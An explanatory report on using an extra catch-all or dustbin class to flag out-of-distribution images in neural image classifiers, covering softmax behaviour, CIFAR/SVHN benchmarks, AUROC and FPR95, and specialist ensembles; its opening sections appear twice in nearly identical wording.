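# Using an extra catch-all class to flag unseen inputs in image classifiers, and how reliable it is

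## Image classifiers, unseen inputs and the extra class

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, and it then gives each new picture a probability for every class on the list. A cat-or-dog classifier, for example, has no output for "neither", so it labels a photograph of a house number as a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. One remedy is to add an output for "none of these", train it on assorted other pictures, and treat a high probability for that output as a warning. Researchers call this output an auxiliary, dustbin, abstention, background, reject or K+1 class. In this report, "catch-all class" covers all of these names, and "catch-all probability" means the probability that the classifier gives to that class.

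Ordinary image classifiers are designed on what is usually called the closed-set assumption, which is that no classes exist beyond those in the training data (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, university lecture notes). For a model trained on cats and dogs, this does no harm as long as the test pictures also show cats and dogs, but outside the laboratory pictures can show an unlimited variety of other things.

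### Why the probabilities force an answer

A network with K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, which go by the name of logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Each of the K outputs is positive, and together they sum to one, so the classifier divides all the probability among the K listed classes, whatever the image shows.

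Suppose the house number produces a logit of 1 for cat and −1 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37, so the classifier reports 88% cat. A photograph of an actual cat might produce much higher logits, 6 and 4, but the classifier would still report 88% cat because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which might have indicated that the picture contains neither animal.

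If a third, catch-all output produces a logit of 3 on the house number, the probabilities become 11.7% cat, 1.6% dog and 86.7% catch-all. On the real cat, with a catch-all logit of 0, they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The two pictures, which had the same two-way probabilities, are now easy to tell apart. But the classifier has to be trained to produce a large catch-all logit on a house number. If that logit were −1, the classifier would still report 78.7% cat.

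An older method uses no extra class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability as the score and treated a low score as suspicious. They acknowledged that this probability can be misleadingly high, because the exponential function in softmax grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91% and printed letters 92%. The method was still useful because correctly classified digits tended to score even higher, so the ranking of scores carried information. This baseline has been the usual point of comparison ever since. In the cat-and-dog example, it cannot separate the cat from the house number, since both score 88%.

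### The basic recipe

To train a catch-all class, developers first collect pictures that show none of the K known classes. These training outliers all get the label K+1 and join the ordinary training images. Developers then train the network as normal, according to *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. That usually means adjusting the network's weights to minimise the average cross-entropy penalty, which for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a picture of a house number is among the training outliers, a catch-all probability of 10.7% (the case with a logit of −1) gives a penalty of 2.24, while a probability of 86.7% gives a penalty of only 0.14.

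There are two ways to interpret the trained network's outputs. The simpler is to pick the class with the highest probability, so the classifier rejects a picture only if the catch-all class scores higher than every known class. The other is to reject any picture whose catch-all probability exceeds a threshold. If the outputs are 50% cat, 15% dog and 35% catch-all, the first method labels the picture "cat", while the second rejects it if the threshold is 30%. The user can also control the rate of false alarms by adjusting the threshold, for instance so that 95% of held-out ordinary pictures pass.

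It helps to know what number the training is aiming at. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary training images around a picture x, q(x) the density of training outliers there, and π the share of outliers in the training mix. A network that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would give x a catch-all probability of

π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

The figure therefore depends on π, which the developers chose, so 30% does not mean a 30% chance that a picture encountered in use is foreign. Pictures unlike anything in either collection are a bigger problem, because p(x) and q(x) are both close to zero for them, the ratio could be anything, and the training images hardly constrain what the network does.

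The standing objection to an extra class is that the example outliers used to train it do not span the space of possible inputs. RBC Borealis reports that, for this reason, a classifier built directly from such examples does not work well in practice. Valdenegro-Toro writes that a closely related method, a separate yes-or-no output trained on foreign images, tends to do well on the kinds of image it was trained with and fail on others, and recommends it only where the foreign data are well known in advance. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) adds that the possible outliers are endless, and that a network that has to classify them as well as the known classes might need to be exceedingly large. I don't think these objections are decisive, because one can measure how well training on a particular set of outliers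 carries over to new images.

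## Image classifiers, unseen inputs and the extra class

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and it then gives each new picture a probability for every class on the list. A cat-or-dog classifier has no output for "neither", so it labels a photograph of a house number as a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. One remedy is to add an output for "none of these", train it on assorted other pictures, and use its probability as a warning that a picture may not belong to any listed class. Other names for this output include auxiliary, dustbin, abstention, background, reject and K+1 class. Here, "catch-all class" covers all of them, and "catch-all probability" means the probability that the classifier gives to that class.

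Ordinary image classifiers are built on the premise that the classes they were trained on are the only ones that exist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), calls this by its usual name, the closed-set assumption. For a model trained on cats and dogs, the assumption does no harm as long as the test pictures also show cats and dogs, but outside the laboratory, pictures can show any number of other things.

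### Why the probabilities force an answer

A network with K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's K outputs are all positive and sum to one, so they divide all of the probability among the K known classes, whatever the image shows.

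If the house number produces a logit of 1 for cat and −1 for dog, the exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37, and the classifier assigns cat a probability of 88%. A photograph of a cat might produce logits of 6 and 4. These are much higher, but the probability is still 88% because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. Softmax therefore discards their overall level, which might have helped show that a picture contains neither animal.

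If a third output, for the catch-all class, produces a logit of 3 on the house number, the probabilities become 11.7% cat, 1.6% dog and 86.7% catch-all. On the real cat, with a catch-all logit of 0, they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The two pictures are now easy to tell apart, even though their two-way probabilities were identical. However, the classifier has to learn during training to produce a large catch-all logit on a house number. If that logit were −1, the classifier would still report 78.7% cat.

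An older method does not need the extra output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability as the score and treated a low one as suspicious. They acknowledged that this probability can be misleading, because the exponential grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91% and printed letters 92%. Correctly classified digits tended to score higher still, so the ranking of scores was still informative. This maximum-softmax baseline became a common point of comparison for later methods. It fails in the cat-and-dog example because the cat and the house number both score 88%.

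### The basic recipe

To train a catch-all class, developers first collect pictures that show none of the K known classes. They label these training outliers K+1 and add them to the ordinary training images. They then train the network as normal, according to *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. This usually means adjusting the network's weights to minimise the average cross-entropy, a penalty that for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For a training outlier showing a house number, the penalty is 2.24 if the catch-all probability is 10.7%, but only 0.14 if it is 86.7%. Outlier exposure, the main alternative, uses the same kind of images but no extra output, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the K classes for those images.

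There are two ways to use the trained network's outputs to flag unseen inputs. The simpler method picks the class with the highest probability, so it flags a picture only if the catch-all class has a higher probability than every known class. The other flags any picture whose catch-all probability exceeds a threshold. If the outputs are 50% cat, 15% dog and 35% catch-all, the first method labels the picture "cat", while the second, with a threshold of 30%, flags it. A threshold also lets the user choose the rate of false alarms, for instance by setting it so that 95% of held-out ordinary pictures pass.

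It helps to know what number the training is aiming at. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary training images around a picture x, q(x) the density of training outliers there, and π the share of outliers in the training mix. A network that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would give x a catch-all probability of

π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

The figure therefore depends on π, which the developers chose, so 30% does not mean a 30% chance that a picture encountered in use is foreign. Pictures unlike anything in either collection are a bigger problem. For these, p(x) and q(x) are both close to zero, so their ratio could be anything, and the training images hardly constrain the network's output.

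The standing objection to the extra class is that example outliers do not span the space of possible inputs. RBC Borealis reports that, for this reason, a classifier built directly from them does not work well in practice. Valdenegro-Toro discusses a closely related method, a separate yes-or-no output trained on foreign images. He writes that it will probably do well on the image sets used in training and fail on others, and recommends it only where the foreign data are well known in advance. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) add that the possible outliers are endless, and that a network that has to classify them as well as the known classes might need to be exceedingly large. These objections do not settle the matter, since one can measure how well training on a given set of outliers generalizes to new images.

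### Familiar images, near and far ones

Researchers call an image in-distribution if it comes from the same source and classes as the labelled training images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from elsewhere, and in the experiments on catch-all classes it shows none of the known classes. Both kinds come from a handful of public image sets.

| Image set | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32×32 pixels |
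| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, among them beaver, orchids, bicycle and skyscraper | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32×32 pixels |
| SVHN (Street View House Numbers) | Digits 0 to 9 from photographs of house numbers | 73,257 training, 26,032 test and 531,131 extra images, 32×32 pixels |
| LSUN | Ten kinds of scene | 10,000 test images, cropped or shrunk to 32×32 pixels |
| TinyImageNet | 200 classes from the large ImageNet collection | 100,000 training and 10,000 test images, 64×64 pixels, often cropped or shrunk to 32×32 |

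The SVHN counts come from the software library TensorFlow. Some papers merge the extra images into the training set, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) do in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for a total of 604,388 training images.

Unseen, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images vary in how much they differ from the training images. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither "automobile" nor "truck" in CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. Both sets come from the same larger collection of web images, so a CIFAR-100 pickup looks like a CIFAR-10 picture in everything but its label, which makes it near OOD. A house number is far OOD because its colours, edges and framing differ as well as its subject. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) counted a change of subject alone as near and an added change of visual domain as far.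 For a CIFAR-10 classifier, its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), puts CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in the near group, and SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes in the far group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

Assembling such tests takes some care. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. They also left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues had made, because a detector can succeed on those just by spotting the visible artifacts of resizing. When a method trains on outliers, the training outliers and the OOD test images must not share categories. The first *OpenOOD* let the two overlap, which turned its supposed test of unseen inputs into ordinary classification.

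### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, or just wrong

A blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog might produce logits of 4 for each of those classes and −2 for the catch-all class. The classifier would then report 50% cat, 50% dog and almost nothing for catch-all. This is the right response, because the picture belongs to one of the known classes and the only doubt is which one. The maximum-softmax baseline would rank this picture as more suspicious than the house number at 88%, because it uses a single score for both kinds of doubt. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes data uncertainty, which comes from noise or disputed labels and does not shrink with more training data, from model uncertainty, which does shrink. The blurred pet mostly raises data uncertainty, while the house number mostly raises model uncertainty.

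A classifier may also mislabel a sharp, ordinary photograph of a cat as a dog. The catch-all probability should be low here too, so a low value does not mean the label is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such errors as a separate problem. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 5% of the test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%.

Researchers disagree about which images count as familiar. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise it, whereas Valdenegro-Toro would count even a dog of a breed missing from the training set as out-of-distribution (OOD). This disagreement doesn't arise for images that show none of the known classes.

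### Scoring a detector

For example, a classifier might give five familiar pictures catch-all probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and five out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures probabilities of 0.08, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Here the OOD image scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs. The three exceptions pair the OOD image at 0.08 with the familiar images at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The AUROC is therefore 88%, where guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

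FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, does fix a threshold. Papers define it in two ways, which can give different results for the same detector and scores. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD images as the positives. They lower the threshold until it catches 95% of them, then report the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. With only five OOD pictures, 95% means all five, so the threshold must fall to 0.08. That also flags three of the five familiar pictures, so FPR95 is 60%. Liang and colleagues count familiar images as the positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of those pass, then report the share of OOD images missed. Keeping all five familiar pictures puts the threshold just above 0.30, which misses only the OOD picture scored 0.08, so FPR95 is 20%.

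Published figures can cause the same confusion. For the maximum-softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues reported 34.7% with cropped TinyImageNet as the OOD set, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.9% as an average over several OOD sets. The second figure does not replicate the first, because Liang's is the rate of missed OOD images and Hendrycks's is the rate of false alarms. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues complained in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that papers cite one another while swapping the two definitions without explanation. Both definitions were still in use in 2026, when *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, counted normal inputs wrongly flagged and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counted OOD inputs missed. Under both definitions, lower is better and an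 uninformative score gives about 95%.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. In the test by Liang and colleagues, the detector that missed 34.7% of the images had an AUROC of 95.3%. Far inputs are also not always easier to detect than near ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the baseline's AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.0% on the near group and 90.7% on the far group, but for a CIFAR-100 classifier it was 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

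Neither measure reflects how rare unseen inputs are in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unseen inputs, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 10% of the 9,900 familiar pictures. It raises 1,085 flags, of which 990 are false alarms.

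## An ensemble of specialists with an auxiliary class, tried on SVHN

An ensemble is a group of networks that classify the same image and pool their answers, usually by averaging their probabilities. In *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning*, Kim, Jung and Park (2021) built one in which each member specialises in a few of the known classes and has a catch-all output, called the auxiliary class, for the others. A member's catch-all class therefore means "outside this member's classes", which is broader than "outside all the known classes". Training it needs no outside images, because a picture of a frog can serve as an outlier for a member that specialises in dogs and trucks. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they also ran the ensemble on house numbers from SVHN, which were not in its training data, and proposed the catch-all probability as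 a measure of uncertainty about unseen images.

### Training only the best member

The method belongs to multiple choice learning, a family of ensemble methods that dates from 2012. Its inventors had two-stage systems in mind, where a first stage proposes several plausible answers and a second stage, perhaps a human operator, picks one. In such a system only one of the proposals has to be right, and the training reflects this. For each image, the oracle loss counts only the smallest penalty among the members:

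L_oracle = Σ_j min_m ℓ(y_j, f_m(x_j))

Here x_j is an image, y_j its correct label, f_m(x_j) the output of member m, and ℓ the penalty, such as cross-entropy. An ordinary, independent ensemble adds up the penalties of all its members. If three members have penalties of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.3 on a picture of a dog, the independent loss is 3.4 and the oracle loss is 0.2. Training on the oracle loss therefore adjusts only the first member. That member gets better at classifying dogs, which makes it more likely to have the lowest penalty on the next dog, and over time the classes become divided among the members.

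The division can be extreme. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017) trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 in this way. One specialized in birds and classified 99.9% of them correctly, another handled airplanes, automobiles and cats, and the other three handled two classes each. All five had an accuracy of at least 93% on their own classes and 0.0% on the others.

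A specialist can be confidently wrong about classes outside its specialty because training barely penalizes those mistakes. The bird specialist's penalties come almost entirely from birds, so it can label a truck "bird" with near certainty. Lee and colleagues checked this by measuring entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability evenly across classes and low when it concentrates it on one. A specialist's entropy was low on classes outside its specialty as well as on its own.

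Averaging several such answers gives poor results. With five members, multiple choice learning had an oracle error of 4.40%, meaning that every member was wrong on that share of the test images, but the averaged answer was wrong on 60.40%. An independent ensemble had an oracle error of 10.65% and an averaged error of 15.34%. With ten members, multiple choice learning reached an oracle error of 0.00% and an averaged error of 76.88%. An oracle error of zero doesn't show that the members are accurate, since ten members that each always named a different class would also achieve it.

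Specialists can also be overconfident without the oracle loss. In *Pool of Experts*, Kim and Choi (2021) warn that networks trained separately on parts of a class list can be confidently wrong about classes they weren't trained on. To address this, they train each expert to imitate a large general network, including on images outside the expert's own classes.

### Even probabilities or a catch-all label

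Lee and colleagues' fix, confident multiple choice learning, keeps the oracle loss and adds a penalty for the members that were not the best on an image. The penalty is zero if the member gives every class the same probability and grows as the output becomes less even. In the experiment with five small networks, this method cut the averaged error from 60.40% to 15.65%. Two further techniques reduced it to 14.78%, slightly below the independent ensemble's error.

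Kim and colleagues object that an even output is ambiguous. In their example, the classes are dog and airplane, member A specialises in dogs and member B in airplanes, and the picture shows an airplane. Under confident multiple choice learning, A should output [1/2, 1/2], which gives a 50% probability of "dog" to something that looks nothing like a dog. B should output [0, 1], so the average is [1/4, 3/4].

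With the extra class, A outputs [0, 0, 1], where the last entry is the catch-all class. The ensemble deletes that entry from every member's output before averaging. This leaves [0, 0] for A and [0, 1] for B, which average to [0, 1/2]. Rescaling the average to sum to one gives [0, 1].

Kim and colleagues tried this on the dogs and airplanes of CIFAR-10. Confidence in the two classes clustered near 0.75 with even probabilities and near 1 with the catch-all class. The averaged error fell only from 3.21% to 3.12%, or about two pictures in 2,000. The extra output therefore mostly changed the ensemble's confidence, which is still useful because an ensemble that is right 97% of the time should be more than 75% confident.

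### Fixing each member's specialty

For an image of class y, the full method minimises

L = Σ_m [ w_m · (−ln p_m(y)) + γ · (1 − w_m) · (−ln p_m(catch-all)) ]

where p_m is the probability that member m assigns, and w_m is 1 if that member specialises in class y and 0 if it does not. Kim and colleagues write the second term as a divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to this ordinary cross-entropy because the target puts all its probability on the catch-all class. They set the weight γ to 0.5, so that failing to reject a foreign class costs half as much as failing to recognise one of the member's own.

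The members start without assigned specialities. For the first five epochs, or passes through the training images, each image goes to the member that does best on it, as under the oracle loss. The catch-all penalty has a weight of 0.01 during this phase. When Kim and colleagues raised that weight to 0.5 in an ensemble of five smaller networks, the oracle error rose from 2.38% to 5.81%. They explain that, in the extreme case, some members specialise in all the images and others in none.

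During training, the program counts how many images of each class have gone to each member. After the fifth epoch, it permanently assigns each class to the member with the highest count. Kim and colleagues call this memory-based assignment. From then on, a cat image that happens to suit the truck specialist still goes to the member assigned to cats. Developers can also give each class several specialists instead of one.

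Because of specialisation, a member that gives most of its training pictures the same label may learn few generally useful features. The last component, the feature fusion module, addresses this. After the first few layers, it combines the simple visual features from all the members, gives more weight to the informative ones, and passes the result back to every member.

The table shows the errors on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks, a common design with 18 layers.

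| Training method | No member right | Averaged answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | 5.10% | 10.18% |
| Multiple choice learning | 3.27% | 56.54% |
| Confident multiple choice learning | 3.36% | 10.83% |
| Catch-all class alone | 3.42% | 12.42% |
| Catch-all class and memory-based assignment | 2.54% | 11.63% |
| Catch-all class and feature fusion | 3.13% | 10.86% |
| All three components | 2.14% | 9.74% |

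The catch-all class alone did worse on the averaged answer than either the even probabilities or the independent ensemble. The complete method beat both, but only with its other two components.

The ensemble of specialists also worked best with more than one specialist per class. With five GoogLeNet networks, another standard design, the averaged error on CIFAR-10 was 8.73% with one specialist per class and 7.05% with three, compared with 7.53% for an independent ensemble. On CIFAR-100, one specialist per class gave an error of 33.71%, far worse than the independent ensemble's 25.65%.

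### The SVHN plot

To test the ensemble on unseen images, Kim and colleagues used five ResNet-18 members trained only on CIFAR-10, with one specialist per class. They plotted the distribution of the catch-all probability for three groups of test images: CIFAR-10 pictures from a member's own classes, CIFAR-10 pictures from the other classes, and SVHN house numbers. The catch-all probability for the house numbers was high, "almost as high as" for the other CIFAR-10 classes, which the members had learned to reject.

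This density plot is the only evidence. Kim and colleagues report no AUROC or FPR95 and set no threshold. Their only unseen dataset is SVHN, which is very different from the CIFAR-10 images the classifier was trained on. They also don't compare the catch-all probability with any other detector, although Lee and colleagues had already run ensemble members trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN and measured the entropy of their outputs. Entropy was high for members trained towards even probabilities, whereas members trained on the oracle loss and an independent ensemble were both overconfident. Lee and colleagues also showed their result as histograms, so readers can't tell from the two papers whether the catch-all probability or the entropy separates house numbers better.

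Still, the plot shows that the members mostly rejected house numbers, even though training hardly constrains what they do with such foreign pictures. One plausible reason is that foreign pictures are so varied that the easiest rule to learn is to look for signs of, say, dogs and trucks and reject everything that lacks them. Such a rule would work well on house numbers but probably badly on the pickup trucks of CIFAR-100, which have most of the features that a truck specialist looks for. The experiment included no near OOD images of this kind.

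### How much of the signal comes from the settings

The calculations in this part and the next are simple arithmetic based on Kim and colleagues' settings and some invented numbers. Kim and colleagues do not make these calculations themselves.

With ten classes, five members and one specialist per class, a member has two classes on average. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of each class, so 80% of the training images carry the catch-all label for a typical member. After weighting by 0.5, they count for 0.4 in the loss, against 0.2 for the images of the member's own classes. Now take a member that has learned nothing about pictures and gives the same output for all of them. It minimises its loss with a catch-all probability of

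0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

A value of two thirds on SVHN would therefore not indicate detection. The classes need not be divided evenly among the members. The same calculation gives 0.82 for a member with one class and 0.54 for a member with three, the range that Lee and colleagues saw in their small networks. Values close to 1 would exceed this baseline, and the comparison with the foreign CIFAR-10 classes suggests that many house numbers did. But the baseline is much higher than the 0.09 that an even split over eleven outputs might suggest.

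The value to beat also depends on the number of specialists per class. With three, a typical member covers six classes, the catch-all label applies to 40% of its training images, and a member that has learned nothing outputs 0.25. This setting gave the better accuracy with GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, but it pushes members towards the catch-all class much less strongly, so the SVHN result may not hold with it.

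### When every member rejects the picture

The warning sign is all five members rejecting the same picture by giving it a high catch-all probability. A high catch-all probability from one member is not a warning, because four of the five should reject even an ordinary picture of a frog, since frogs belong to the fifth.

This affects how to combine the members. In a perfect ensemble, the average catch-all probability would be 0.8 for a familiar picture and 1 for an unseen one, a narrow gap. The lowest of the five probabilities would be 0 for the familiar picture and 1 for the unseen one, so it makes a better score. Kim and colleagues' plot cannot show how well this score works, because it gives the spread of the catch-all probability but not whether the occasional low values fall on the same house numbers or different ones.

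The difference can be large because a single wrong acceptance cancels the warning. Suppose each of five members wrongly accepts 5% of unseen images, and these errors are independent. All five then reject 0.95^5, or 77.4%, of the unseen images, and at least one accepts the other 22.6%. With ten members, that share would be 40.1%. For five members to miss only 5% of unseen images, each could accept only about 1%.

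The five members probably don't err independently, since the feature fusion module gives them all the same low-level features. The ensemble would miss 5% of unseen images if every member accepted the same ones, and 25% if no two members accepted the same one.

The ensemble can also wrongly flag a familiar picture as unseen. This happens, for example, if the frog specialist fails to recognise an odd-looking frog and the other four specialists correctly reject it.

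The way the ensemble produces its final answer can also turn a near-certain rejection by every member into a confident wrong label. Suppose the specialist in trucks and dogs gives a house number a probability of 98% for the catch-all class, 1.9% for truck and 0.1% for dog. The other four members each give the catch-all class 99.9% and put the remaining 0.1% on one of their own classes. The ensemble then deletes the catch-all entries, which leaves 2.4 percentage points in total, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Truck had 1.9 of those points, so the final answer is "truck" with a probability of 79%.

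The same rescaling turned [0, 1/2] into [0, 1] in the dog-and-airplane example, but it did no harm there because one member had recognised the picture. Anyone using the catch-all class as a warning has to read its value before the class is deleted.

### The same principle, measured

*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) also flags an image only if every group of classes rejects it, and it reports proper measurements. It uses one network instead of five and divides the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1k collection into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and its own "others" output. A training picture of a dog is labeled "dog" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so this method needs no outside images either. The score is the lowest "others" probability among the eight groups.

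The detector's average AUROC was 90.1% on four sets of unseen images (plants, textures and two collections of scenes), against 79.3% for the maximum-softmax baseline. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 40.0% of the unseen ones and the baseline missed 77.0%. The detector's miss rate ranged from 9.3% on the plants to 60.4% on the textures.

Huang and Li also tried assigning the classes to groups at random, and the detector still beat the baseline on three of the four sets. This result is mildly encouraging for Kim and colleagues' method, where the groups emerge from training and may not make sense to a person. One member of Lee and colleagues' ensemble specialized in airplanes, automobiles and cats, which is an odd grouping.

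However, Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with *MOS* in their benchmark. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same combination as in the SVHN plot, its AUROC was 71.5% on the near group and 76.4% on the far group, which includes SVHN. The baseline scored 88.0% and 90.7%. *MOS* was also unstable, with a standard deviation of about six points on the far group over three training runs. On ImageNet-1k, it trailed the baseline by about three points on near images and two on far ones, though this test used a different network and mostly different unseen images from Huang and Li's.

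These results neither replicate nor refute the SVHN plot, because they come from a network with several groups of outputs, not an ensemble with fused features and a weighted loss. But they provide the closest thing to an AUROC for unanimous rejection on CIFAR-10, and it was well below that of a score that needs no extra class. Before relying on Kim and colleagues' ensemble, I would want to see its corresponding figure.

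### Disagreement as the warning

Specialists can also flag suspect inputs without a catch-all output. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) used disagreement among specialists to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier.

They began by altering training images and recording which wrong classes the network chose. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they put the most frequent wrong answers, enough to cover at least 80% of the confusions, in one subset and the remaining classes in another. They trained a specialist on each of the 20 subsets and a generalist on all ten classes. Every class belongs to exactly one subset in each pair, so a clear picture of a ship, for example, should get 11 votes for "ship", ten from specialists and one from the generalist.

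If some class gets all 11 votes, the ensemble averages the outputs of those 11 members, and the confidence stays high. Otherwise, it averages all 21 members. The leading class then has at most ten of the 21 votes, or 48%, so its average probability is usually below one half. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, derive a general ceiling of 0.5 + 1/(2M) for M members and use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they don't have to tune one for each dataset.

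Their derivation assumes that when a member votes for one class, it gives almost no probability to the others. The derivation therefore relies on the overconfidence that both Lee and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tried to remove. A specialist cannot reject an image from outside its subset of classes, so it votes firmly for one of its own. These votes tend to scatter when the image is unfamiliar, and this disagreement flags the image as a possible unseen input.

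In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, the ensemble of specialists misclassified and failed to reject 25.7% of the images altered by one standard attack, compared with 36.6% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and 59.4% for a single one. But its error on unaltered images was higher, at 21.3% against 12.1% for the single network, counting both wrong answers that the ensemble accepted and right answers that it rejected. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, also showed with handwritten digits that an attacker who knows about the defence can get the specialists to vote unanimously for a wrong class.

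Neither of the two papers on disagreement tested pictures of unseen classes. Some members may still recognise the ship in an altered picture of one, but no member was trained to recognise house numbers. It is therefore unclear how much the members' votes would differ on SVHN.

Kim and colleagues' ensemble cannot produce this kind of disagreement with one specialist per class, because no two members share a class. Its members can still disagree in another way, when two of them accept an image that cannot belong to both their classes. If each of the five members independently accepts 5% of unseen images, two or more will accept 2.3% of them. Flagging these as well would reduce the misses only from 22.6% to 20.4%. Three specialists per class would make the first kind of disagreement possible, since all three truck specialists should accept a real truck, while only one might accept a house number.

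There appears to be no later test of the catch-all probability from such an ensemble. Work on the underlying training method continues; *Compote* (2026), for example, applies it to recommender systems. *CHASE* (2026), a study of when a model should decline to answer, compares several methods, including a network with five outputs trained in a similar way. It decides whether to accept that network's answers using the variance of the outputs, which is again a measure of disagreement.

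## A dustbin class, and the images used to fill it

Each specialist in Kim and colleagues' ensemble could learn its catch-all class from the other members' pictures. A single network that covers all the known classes has no such supply, so its developers must find training outliers elsewhere or make them. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) compared several sources in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*. They call the extra output a dustbin class and fill it with photographs from another public image set and with blends of familiar images. Their networks rejected from none to almost all of the house numbers in SVHN, depending on the known classes and the contents of the dustbin.

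### Two moons and the space around them

An ordinary network divides the whole space of possible inputs among its known classes, although the training images occupy only a small part of it. Abbasi and colleagues call this over-generalisation. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which each input is two numbers, so every possible input is a point on a page. The training points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A small ordinary network draws a boundary between the crescents and assigns every point on the page to one class or the other, out to the edges.

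A dustbin class helps only if its training points are in the right places. Points along the boundary produce a rejected strip between the crescents and leave most of the page as it was. A tight cluster beside one crescent does little for the rest of the page. When the points are spread evenly around both crescents, the network rejects most of the empty space.

This partly answers the objection that example outliers can never span the space of possible inputs. In the toy problem they don't have to, because the network extends the rejected region outwards from the points that surround the crescents. But two crescents are easy to surround in two dimensions. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody can see whether a set of outliers surrounds ten classes in a space with that many dimensions.

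### Even misclassification as a selection rule

Abbasi and colleagues therefore propose an indirect check. Developers train an ordinary network on the known classes, show it the candidate outliers, and count how many it assigns to each class. If the counts are roughly equal, the candidates probably lie near all the classes, and the set is a good choice for the dustbin. If most of the candidates fall into a few classes, unseen inputs can still be mistaken for the other classes.

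An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 put most SVHN images into five of its ten classes but spread CIFAR-100 images more evenly. A network trained on CIFAR-100 spread TinyImageNet images more evenly than LSUN images. Under the rule, the more evenly spread set is the better dustbin set, so CIFAR-100 is recommended for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100.

They also add interpolated images to these photographs. To make one, they take a correctly classified picture, find its nearest neighbour from another class, as measured in the network's last convolutional layer, and average the two pixel by pixel. The result might be a faint cat superimposed on a faint dog. These blends are meant to fill the gaps between classes, where many adversarial examples lie.

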